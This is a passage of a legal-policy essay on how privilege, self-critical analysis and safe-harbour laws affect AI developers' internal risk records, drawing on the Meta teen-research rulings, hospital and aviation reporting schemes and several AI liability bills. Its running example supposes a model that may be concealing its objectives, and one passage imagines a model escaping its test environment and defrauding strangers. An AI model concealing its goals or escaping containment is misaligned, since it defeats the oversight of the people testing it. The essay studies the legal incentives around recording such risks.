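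The retailer Target had more success keeping its analysis privileged after its own breach. One team from Verizon carried out an ordinary investigation for the payment-card companies, while another helped Target's lawyers prepare for lawsuits. In 2015, a court largely protected the second team's work, partly because the plaintiffs could see what the first team had found. Running two investigations costs more, and it helps the engineers only if the ordinary team writes down what it learns. The interviews with breach lawyers showed that many of them had nobody write a report at all after the Capital One ruling.

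An AI company could repeat Capital One's mistake without noticing. If its evaluations team already produces a risk assessment before every release, having the general counsel request the next one would do little to make it privileged. An analysis answering a lawyer's question about the duty to warn customers would have a stronger claim to privilege, because the evaluations team doesn't normally answer that question.

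### Showing the analysis to auditors and regulators

A company can also lose protection by sharing a document. Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, and most federal courts hold that showing a document to an outside auditor breaks it. Work-product protection is harder to lose. It usually ends only if the company shows the document to an adversary or makes it much easier for one to get. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit held that Dow Chemical could show its auditor a document prepared for litigation without automatically losing this protection.

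A regulator is harder to treat as being on the company's side, because it may later sue the company. Most federal appeals courts reject "selective waiver", which would let a company show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2012, even for companies that had a confidentiality agreement with the government. Congress has made an exception for documents that banks share with their supervisors, but frontier developers have no general equivalent.

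Relying on privilege conflicts with the move towards openness in AI safety policy. Opening risk reports to outside reviewers and many employees, as Anthropic's policy does, makes the reports more credible but would weaken a claim that they are confidential legal advice. A developer can give its auditors the test results and withhold the legal memo, but an auditor who suspects that the memo contains the developer's real worries will trust the rest of the file less.

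Using the analysis in court can also end the protection. DeMarchi (2025), in *Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, notes that a party can waive either kind of protection by putting the information at issue. In a copyright suit by music publishers against Anthropic, the court treated the prompts for an investigation of an AI model as a lawyer's protected work. But once a party planned to rely on the investigation as evidence, it had to produce all the prompts and outputs its investigators and witnesses had used, including the failed attempts. Cox reports that the judge said the other side was entitled to see all the results, not only the chosen ones.

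Likewise, if a developer ran 40 privileged safety tests for concealment and wanted the jury to hear about the three reassuring ones, it should expect to disclose the other 37. KBR narrowly avoided a similar disclosure. The trial judge held that the company had given up privilege by mentioning its investigation in a court filing. *In Re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (Wilkins, 2015) overturned that ruling too, but KBR had to go to an appeals court twice to keep its documents privileged.

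### A privilege for self-criticism

Some judges have tried to protect candid analysis whether or not a lawyer was involved. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), the family of a patient who had died asked for the minutes of meetings where medical staff had reviewed the death. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C. refused to order their release unless the family could show exceptional necessity. It reasoned that doctors would not criticise one another constructively if each suggestion could become an accusation in a malpractice suit. This protection became known as the self-critical analysis privilege, and companies later tried to extend it to safety reviews, employment audits and environmental reports.

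The idea fits the sample entry better than attorney-client privilege does. It would protect the researcher's criticism because the criticism is useful, so nobody would have to pretend the researcher wrote it for a lawyer. But few courts have accepted it outside medicine, and the leading case concerned something very like a risk register.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee from before the accident. The Ninth Circuit set out the conditions that supporters of the privilege had proposed:

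- The document comes from a critical self-analysis by the party that wants to protect it.
- The public has a strong interest in the free flow of that kind of information.
- People would produce less of it if opponents could obtain it.
- The company expected the document to stay confidential and has kept it so.

The court ordered disclosure because routine safety reviews failed the third condition. Companies have many other reasons to carry out these reviews, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow, so the judges thought fear of disclosure would rarely prevent them. They left open whether investigations after an accident might deserve more protection. In 2000, the same court noted that it had still not recognised the privilege.

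The *Dowling* judges were probably right that companies will go on holding safety meetings, but they gave less weight to what people will say there. A committee can meet regularly and keep full minutes without mentioning what worries its members most. Cybersecurity lawyers have since described toning down assessments that their clients still commissioned.

Even a court that accepted the privilege would probably protect only opinions and recommendations, not test results. Courts have also refused to apply it against government agencies, so it would help little with FTC demands. California state courts can't create it because the state's evidence code leaves new privileges to the legislature. Legislatures have protected some hospital reviews and safety reports by statute, but developers should not promise their researchers that judges will protect a risk register.

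### Four documents about Meta's research

The fullest recent test of lawyers' privilege over safety research came in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta, filed in October 2023 over harm to young users. In 2025, the District's lawyers pointed out that four of the internal documents Meta had handed over seemed to contain legal advice. Meta, which had handed over the four by mistake, took them back and claimed privilege. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that Meta couldn't withhold them.

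The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already defending a large federal case on the same subject. They record researchers telling one another what the lawyers had advised. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes their contents:

| | What the researchers discussed |
|---|---|
| Documents 1 and 2 | Advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them |
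| Document 3 | Lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits |
| Document 4 | Advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content |

Williams noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work. The District also argued that Meta gave up its privilege in 2021, when a senior executive publicly denied that the company buried unwelcome research. Williams rejected that argument because the executive had neither revealed legal advice nor spoken to gain an advantage in court.

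The District won on the crime-fraud exception. Under D.C. law, the exception covers crime, fraud and other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". The District had to show only probable cause, a fairly low standard. On 23 October 2025, Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its potential liability. The order did not decide whether Meta had done so.

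Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). It asked Williams to reconsider, but Williams refused on 5 January 2026. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that the judge said Meta couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages.

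Within ten days, two California judges had reviewed the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. In the federal case, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang read sworn statements from the employees and asked what had happened to the underlying research. Most of the messages concerned Project MYST, the survey on parental supervision that later came up at the Los Angeles trial. The researchers had discussed changing the study proposal but kept its language. The slides in Document 4 were changed, but Meta still had the earlier versions of both the proposal and the slides.

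Kang therefore found that nobody had destroyed evidence or altered it irreversibly. Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that the order let Meta keep the lawyers' advice confidential but required it to produce the earlier and later drafts, so that the plaintiffs could see every change. If the earlier drafts turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could ask for the advice again.

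The state court in Los Angeles went further, holding that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, "so long as evidence concerning such research is not destroyed" or concealed in litigation. The plaintiffs could criticise Meta's research choices but couldn't see the legal advice behind them.

The split comes partly from different rules. Under D.C. law, the exception requires probable cause and covers some misconduct that is neither crime nor fraud, while the Ninth Circuit generally requires proof that the exception more likely than not applies. The judges also had different evidence, because Williams declined to consider the sworn statements that Kang relied on. More fundamentally, they disagreed because Williams thought a lawyer could do wrong by shaping research to make liability harder to prove, while the California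 judges asked whether any evidence was missing.

The California approach is easier for a company to follow, but it leaves a large gap for speculative risks. If a lawyer tells the researcher to delete the sample entry, the earlier version may survive on a server. But if the lawyer advises against running the third test, there are no results to record or destroy. The families in the blackout case could tell the jury that the company never ran the test, but in a California state court they probably couldn't find out that a lawyer had advised against it.

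### The Chamber's brief and the District's reply

Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders, and business groups supported it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that any advice on reducing legal risk may make a case harder to prove, so hardly any such advice would be safe if "obfuscating" liability were enough to defeat privilege. The brief also disputes Williams's January reasoning that the messages were direct evidence of a consumer fraud. It argues that this reasoning could cost a company its privilege whenever somebody accused it of fraud, even if the advice had done nothing to further a fraud.

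The brief also says that lawyers routinely warn employees that an opponent may obtain what they write, and flag drafts that present one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. The brief describes this useful work fairly. Adding "the researcher suspects" to the sample entry would make it more accurate, and a researcher should be able to get that advice in confidence. But a lawyer could also advise removing the suspicion, which would leave the researcher's concern out of the entry. The brief would protect the lawyer's advice in both cases, as long as nobody destroyed evidence.

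The Chamber and NetChoice also predict that if privilege is uncertain, companies will consult lawyers less and censor themselves more. This is plausible, but it fits these four documents poorly. They describe employees who did consult lawyers and whose lawyers advised them to cut, redesign or block research, so confidential legal advice was helping to produce the self-censorship that the brief warns about.

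MLex's *DC opposes Meta motion to reconsider order requiring it to turn over* (2025) reports that the District answered Meta's request for reconsideration by saying that "the cat is out of the bag" and that the company should hand over the documents, which the District's lawyers had already read. Hughes (2025), in *DC judge correctly ruled Meta likely violated crime-fraud exemption, DC AG says*, adds that several state attorneys general were investigating Meta when Meta's lawyers gave their advice. The timing is the District's better argument. Reading a document doesn't make it less privileged, but changing research because investigators may ask for it comes closer to interfering with the investigation.

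On 16 July 2026, the Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for mandamus, an emergency order that higher courts rarely grant. The judges would have issued one only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026), and they saw no adequate basis for issuing the order. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) rightly summarises the result narrowly, as a holding that Williams had made no clear and indisputable error. The court left the orders in place without deciding how far the exception should reach in an ordinary appeal.

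By September 2025, copyright plaintiffs had tried to use the crime-fraud exception to get lawyers' messages about pirated books from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta again averts loss of attorney-client privilege on Kadrey's asserted crime-fraud* (2025). Meta had twice defeated the attempt against it.

### When a lawyer edits research

A ruling at the federal trial in August 2026 may matter more to AI researchers than the split over crime and fraud. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, was due to testify that the company's lawyers had pushed for changes to research findings. Meta objected that this was privileged. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to impose a blanket ban on the testimony, saying lawyers' comments on ongoing research were "business advice" and therefore not protected.

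Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) recounts the judge's example. A researcher writes report A, a lawyer gives privileged advice to change it, and the company publishes a revised version, A1. The lawyer's message may stay secret, but the researcher can still tell the jury what was in A. So a lawyer's edits to the sample entry in the register might not be privileged, and even if they were, the original wording could still be revealed.

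Gonzalez Rogers ruled from the bench about one witness, and other judges don't have to agree. She protected another exhibit because it consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. The judge in Los Angeles had restricted Sattizahn's testimony under California's own rules. A developer in San Francisco therefore can't know whether a lawyer's note on a risk assessment will be privileged until it knows which court will hear the case.

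Legal editing can also keep executives from learning about a risk. On 25 August, the states' lawyers revealed that Instagram's in-house counsel had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to reduce its chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". The chief executive testified, "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. The next day, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1bn to settle with 29 states. The trial had covered far more than this episode, so the timing doesn't show that the episode prompted the settlement.

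Meta has since had to re-examine many of its privilege claims. In September, the judge ordered it to review 300 documents again after plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use when they log a withheld document. In October, Meta agreed to a wider review of at least 20,000 documents a week, supervised by a retired judge.

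*Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions* (Lozano, 2026) describes a filing in which the plaintiffs say that, by mid-November, Meta had reversed its privilege claims on about 93% of the documents it had re-examined. Those documents may not be typical of the rest. The plaintiffs want the judge to tell jurors that Meta withheld records. Meta says its lawyers acted in good faith and calls the request for sanctions a tactic. A hearing is due on 14 December, and if the plaintiffs succeed, Meta's privilege claims will become evidence that it had something to hide.

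### Where to put the sample entry

A sensible lawyer would leave the engineering in the open register and keep only the legal questions for a memo. For the rewritten sample entry, the division might look like this:

| Content | Where it belongs | Could plaintiffs get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model skipped a step in 3 of 100 runs, then in 2 of 100 | Register | Yes |
| It may be concealing its objectives or may just summarise badly | Register | Yes |
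| Run a third test and keep the model in the closed environment until then | Register | Yes |
| Must the company warn customers, investors or a regulator? | Memo from counsel | Probably not |
| How might a jury read the entry? | Memo from counsel | Probably not |

Legal privilege protects a lawyer's advice well but a researcher's suspicion hardly at all. A company that adopts it to encourage candour will be disappointed, because the suspicion is what people are afraid to write down. The company will be tempted to put the suspicion in the lawyer's memo too.

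The loss would first affect how the engineers design the third test. Someone who thinks the model summarises badly will ask it to list every step, but someone who thinks it may be hiding things will also want a test that doesn't reveal what the researchers are looking for. An engineer who can see only the gaps in the plan has little reason to think of the harder test, and may close the entry after the easy one finds no problem.

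Privilege would also keep the hypothesis from other people. The engineer who controls the closed environment will know that the model has to stay there "on legal advice", but not which exceptions would be dangerous. A researcher who knows of a harmless explanation will never get to offer it, so secrecy can prolong a false alarm as easily as it can hide a real risk.

Counsel could let all these people read the memo. But the more that engineers use it to run tests and decide on releases, the more it looks like Capital One's report, a business document in which lawyers were only incidentally involved.

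Putting the analysis under privilege may also weaken the company's own defence. Boeing's directors won their case partly because the judge could read what managers had told them and how the directors had responded. If a developer's best evidence of care is in a privileged memo, it must waive privilege to use the memo, and the judge may then order it to produce everything else its lawyers wrote on the subject.

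## Whether safe harbours produce fuller records

Legal privilege keeps opponents from reading a document, but it tends to keep engineers from reading it too. A safe harbour can leave the sample entry in the open register and limit what outsiders may do with it. Safe harbours vary greatly in what the public gives up in return. American hospitals can keep some safety analyses out of court, and polluters who report their own violations pay smaller fines. Several recent AI bills would have gone much further by protecting developers from lawsuits over the harm itself.

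### Hospital reports that stay out of court

In 1999, the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. It recommended legal protection for staff reports of errors, and Congress provided it in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. To get the protection, a hospital sets up a system for collecting reports to send to a patient safety organisation, an outside body on a federal list. What staff write for that purpose becomes "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain it through discovery or use it as evidence in any court.

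The protection doesn't extend to medical records, bills or other original records, or to anything the hospital collects separately. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose, the family can get the chart that shows the dose, but not the nurse's report that two drugs come in nearly identical boxes. A similar law for AI would protect the hypothesis that the model may be concealing its objectives, but not the test results. The Act also forbids employers to punish people who report in good faith, and a similar rule for AI would help researchers who fear dismissal more than lawsuits.

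Courts have narrowed the protection where other laws require hospitals to keep records. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital could not claim the protection for an incident report that state rules required it to create. The federal health department took a similar position in 2016, and Florida's Supreme Court followed in 2017, relying partly on a state constitutional right to records of medical mistakes. A federal appeals court read the protection more broadly in 2024, rejecting the idea that a document must serve no other purpose to qualify. An AI developer would face the same dispute, because a growing number of laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks.

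It is unclear how much the Act has increased reporting by hospital staff. Federal inspectors reviewed the charts of Medicare patients from October 2008, just before the first patient safety organisations opened, and found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had missed 86% of the cases of harm. When they repeated the review for October 2018, the systems had missed about half. But the two reviews did not measure exactly the same thing, and hospitals had meanwhile adopted electronic records and begun to face financial penalties for some infections. The inspectors also found that staff mostly failed to report harm because they didn't recognise it as reportable, a problem that legal protection does little to solve.

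### What pilots and controllers report

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, has run the scheme since 1976.

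A pilot or air traffic controller sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may telephone with questions before they remove the names and add the report to a public database. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

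- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days.

Injured passengers lose nothing under this arrangement, since it limits only what the FAA can do.

The scheme received a few hundred reports a month at first and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. This growth is a poor measure of immunity's effect, because there are also more flights, electronic forms are easier to fill in, and airlines now forward reports from their own programmes. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

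A better comparison is Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 that made reports by pilots and controllers confidential and protected people who reported promptly from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, described the results in a 2003 conference paper. Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase came from less serious events, but reports of aircraft coming too close together also roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the figures don't separate the effect of protection from the effect of compulsion.

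These schemes work partly because the person who writes the report gets the benefit. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days may keep flying. The researcher who writes the sample entry would not personally owe the families in the blackout case anything, so a safe harbour for the company would affect the researcher only indirectly, by giving the company's lawyers less reason to discourage the entry. Immunity also gives little incentive to report speculative risks, because a pilot who tells NASA about a hazard that has not yet caused any trouble has no violation to excuse.

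### Lower fines for companies that confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded confessions by companies since 1996. Its fines normally have two parts:

fine = money saved by breaking the law + amount for the seriousness of the violation

Under the agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks and reports it within 21 days can avoid the entire part of the penalty based on seriousness. If it found the violation by chance, it can avoid 75% of that part. It must also fix the problem, usually within 60 days, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. For example, a factory that saved $200,000 by installing a filter late might owe that amount plus $1m for seriousness. If it met the conditions for the full reduction, it would owe the agency only the $200,000, though neighbours who breathed the fumes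 could still sue.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number had risen every year. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared these cases with the ones the agency found itself and concluded, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Companies were more likely to admit to faulty paperwork than to illegal emissions.

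Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if inspectors had recently visited or taken action against them, and also if a state law gave them immunity for the violations they disclosed. So a safe harbour can increase disclosure, but it seems to work best when there is also a real chance of getting caught. A 2011 paper by the same researchers found that companies which reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, so the reports may have had value beyond the information they contained.

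About half of US states, beginning with Oregon in 1993, passed laws that protected companies' environmental audits from disclosure, reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations, or both. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers in 1998 and found no sign that these laws led to more auditing. The EPA opposed protecting audits from disclosure, partly because this could hide evidence of pollution from the public.

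Under a similar policy, AI developers would probably report missed deadlines and incomplete forms. The sample entry would not qualify because two ambiguous test results are not a violation. Inspectors also can't easily find a suspicion that nobody wrote down, so the threat of discovery, which seems to make companies confess, would be weak.

### Illinois and the largest disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1bn of property damage. The model must also have helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or have acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer would have had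 to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's tests. It would have lost the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The shield would have produced strange results around its threshold. Suppose the blackout came from conduct that would be criminal in a human, and did less than $1bn of property damage. Victims could sue the developer for carelessness if the number of people killed or seriously injured was 90, but not if it was 110.

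There is a case for limiting liability when a harm is too large for any company to pay for, since the victims couldn't collect most of the money anyway. But several frontier developers could pay a $1bn claim, so the threshold in SB 3444 was much too low for this argument to justify it.

OpenAI testified for the bill and said in April that it supported "approaches like this", according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic opposed it, calling the protection a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who were equally critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on the defendant's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called it "pretty indefensible" to give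 near-total protection in exchange for such weak requirements.

A month later, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's safe harbour and that people had mistaken its silence on it for an endorsement. It said it had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the testimony and reports that both companies had endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315. SB 3444 never got out of committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

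### Why a thin report would have been enough

SB 3444 would have made companies publish a protocol and a report on each model, but it gave them little reason to include much detail. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of how the developer tested for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms, and developers could redact trade secrets and any proprietary information. The report had to summarise only the assessments that the developer's own protocol called for, so it could leave out concealed objectives if the protocol included no test for them.

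A detailed protocol would also have been riskier for the company, because the shield depended on following it. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of missing each promise it makes, and the chances are independent. With 5 promises, the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

With 50 promises, it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A lawyer who wanted to keep the shield would therefore strike out most of the promises.

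The bill excused a developer from publishing anything new if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference between its latest model and one it had already evaluated. An internal entry about odd behaviour in the latest model would make it harder to claim that no difference was foreseeable. A developer could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The European route would have demanded more, but developers were free to choose another.

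The exception for recklessness had a worse effect on internal records. If the shield stops ordinary negligence claims, plaintiffs can win only by showing that the company knowingly disregarded a danger. To show that, they need evidence of what the company knew, such as the sample entry.

The earlier blackout figures, for a company that has already warned the public, show how this could work. Suppose that under the shield the company pays only if a jury finds it reckless, in which case it owes the full $6bn. Suppose also that the chance of such a finding is 5% without an entry and 10% with one.

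| | Expected cost with no entry | Expected cost with an entry | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $1.00m | $1.30m | 23% |
| Shield with an exception for recklessness | $0.30m | $0.60m | 50% |

The entry adds $0.30m in both cases. But with the shield, an accident costs the company much less, so preventing one saves it less, and the entry has to halve the risk to pay for itself. These numbers are invented. A shield without the exception would remove the problem, but it would do so by protecting reckless companies as well.

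### A federal shield for professional tools

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower safe harbour in the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. It would protect a developer from liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model to serve a client and the model makes an error, but the client could still sue the professional. In the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis denied that this was blanket immunity and pointed to what developers would have to publish.

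The bill would require developers to publish considerably more than SB 3444 would, including a technical description of the model, the instructions that shape its behaviour, and documentation of its known limitations and failure modes. A developer could redact the instructions only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. After discovering a new and material failure mode, it would have 30 days to update these documents. If it missed the deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm.

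This gives companies a decent reason to publish confirmed failures, but much less reason to publish suspicions. The two ambiguous results in the sample entry are hardly a discovery, so the 30 days would not begin. A clear result from the third test would start them, and the company would then have to tell its customers that the model hides things. A company that didn't want to do this could delay the third test, although deliberately avoiding the test might count as recklessness, which the bill doesn't protect.

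The RISE Act would probably not apply to the blackout, because the power company's staff were running their employer's grid, not serving a client. The bill also has little support. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action since Lummis introduced it in June 2025.

### Certificates in place of lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that a government commission license several competing private organisations to certify AI developers and audit them each year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued in tort when its customers misused its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for carelessness, every developer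 that had relied on that certifier would also lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

Ball argues that AI will be a foundation for other activity, like electricity or the telephone network, and that nobody sues the telephone company when a fraudster makes a call. By Ball's account, lawsuits are also an inefficient way to help victims, because only about half the money awarded reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. That criticism is fair, but the proposal includes no similar fund for people harmed by AI.

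The analogy is much weaker when the model itself misbehaves, and Ball largely accepts this. The shield would not cover a model that escaped from the developer's own test environment and defrauded strangers. It probably would not cover the blackout either, because the power company did not misuse anything. The plan would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the legal fear behind the sample entry. Its main benefit would be an annual audit in which the auditor could ask to see the register.

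Ball also suggests a variant in which full protection stops at a set level of harm, such as $500m of property damage. Above that level, courts would either presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless plaintiffs proved otherwise, or give the developer no protection. This is more sensible than the Illinois threshold because protection weakens as the harm grows.

California came close to adopting a version of the idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analysed SB 813, a bill that would originally have made certification a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, and which hoped to become a certifier. The committee's staff warned that companies using a certified model would have a reason not to examine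 its dangers, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally. Business groups disliked the bill's vague standards and its exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, while consumer lawyers objected that it took away victims' rights.

The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that certified developers had taken due care. Plaintiffs could rebut it with contrary evidence, and the sample entry would have been an obvious choice. Legislators later dropped the presumption too, as the successive versions summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The bill had become a plan for auditing standards by July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

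Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for approving auditors, and no developer has to hire an auditor. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the approved standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The consumer lawyers had said courts could already do roughly this. The rule gives a careful developer some credit without taking anything from victims, but it doesn't stop plaintiffs from quoting the register.

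### How the safe harbours compare

In the table, the entry for SB 813 describes the 2025 version with the presumption.

| | What it protects | Main condition | Who can still see the record | What injured people lose | Would the sample entry qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety Act | Safety reports and analyses | Staff prepare them for a patient safety organisation | The hospital and that organisation | The analysis, but not the medical record | Yes, if a similar law covered AI |
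| NASA reporting | The person reporting, from FAA penalties | A report within ten days | NASA, and the public once NASA has removed the names | Nothing | Yes, but there is no penalty to waive |
| EPA audit policy | The company, from part of a fine | Prompt disclosure and repair | The EPA, and often the public | Nothing | No |
| SB 3444 | The developer, from suits over the largest harms | A published protocol and report | Plaintiffs trying to prove recklessness | Nearly all claims against the developer | No, and the report could omit it |
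| RISE Act | The developer, from suits over errors in professional work | Published documentation, including known failures | Plaintiffs with a claim outside the shield | Most claims against the developer, but not the professional | Not until somebody confirms it |
| SB 813 | The developer, by presuming due care | Certification | The certifier and plaintiffs | An easier case to prove | No, and it could help rebut the presumption |
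| Ball's proposal | The developer, from suits over customers' misuse | Certification | The certifier, and plaintiffs with a claim outside the shield | Most claims over misuse | No, because it concerns the model's own conduct |

The four AI proposals limit injured people's legal claims the most, yet they do the least to encourage a researcher to write something like the sample entry. They reward publication or certification, neither of which requires a researcher to write down a suspicion. The schemes in medicine and aviation are more likely to encourage such an entry because they protect the act of reporting.

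Another kind of AI safe harbour protects people outside the company. An independent researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in a model may break the developer's terms of use and risk losing access or being sued. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted protection for such researchers and for auditors, provided the auditors follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody answers for harm. Protecting researchers and auditors could produce more evidence about models, and a researcher's letter might prompt a developer to open an entry in its risk record. But it would not help the employee who wrote the sample entry, and plaintiffs could use the letter as further evidence that the developer had notice of the risk.

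### A rule for speculative entries

A legislature could protect the suspicion without shielding the company from the claim. The rule might read:

> A plaintiff may not use a recorded hypothesis to prove that a company knew of a danger, or to support punitive damages, if the hypothesis meets three conditions. First, no test or incident had confirmed it when its author wrote it. Second, the author must have entered it in the company's regular risk register within 14 days of the observation behind it. Third, the company must have named an owner, recorded a decision within 30 days, and reviewed that decision before release. The rule does not cover test results, decisions or failures to act, and it does not limit what regulators, auditors or plaintiffs may read. A company that relies on the entry in court loses the protection.

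Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is a model for a safe harbour. If a company repairs a staircase after someone falls, the injured person can't use the repair to prove that the company had been careless. But they can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer staircase was possible if the company denies it.

In the blackout case, the families could tell the jury about all three test results and the company's decision to release the model anyway. An expert could testify that a careful developer would have suspected concealment. But the families' lawyer couldn't show the jury the words "may conceal its objectives" and argue that the company knew. The company would keep this protection only if someone had reviewed the decision before release. Otherwise, the jury would see the whole entry.

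The rule could make writing the entry cheaper for the company than writing nothing. With public warnings in place, writing the entry and cutting the risk by a fifth had an expected legal cost of $1.04m, compared with $1.00m for writing nothing. That cost would fall to $0.80m if the rule removed all the extra legal risk created by the entry, and to $0.92m if it removed half. In the second case, the company would still gain by writing the entry if the safety work cost less than the $0.08m saved in expected legal costs.

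### Objections from both sides

Defence lawyers would say that this is too little, because the plaintiffs could still read the entry, use it to find witnesses and, if the court allowed, show it to a reporter. Research on medical apologies supports the objection. Many states keep doctors' apologies out of malpractice trials, but in 2019 Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and W. Kip Viscusi found that these laws generally had not reduced the risk of liability, and that doctors who did not perform surgery had become more likely to be sued. An apology can tell patients that something went wrong, and their lawyers can then look for admissible evidence. The sample entry could do the same, so removing half of the extra legal risk might be a good result for a rule.

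Federal courts also generally apply their own rules of evidence, even to claims under state law, so a California version of the rule might not bind a federal judge in San Francisco. Congress would have to pass it, and recent drafts there take a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers. A narrow rule of evidence might fit into such a bill as a concession to the companies, since it would leave the new duties intact.

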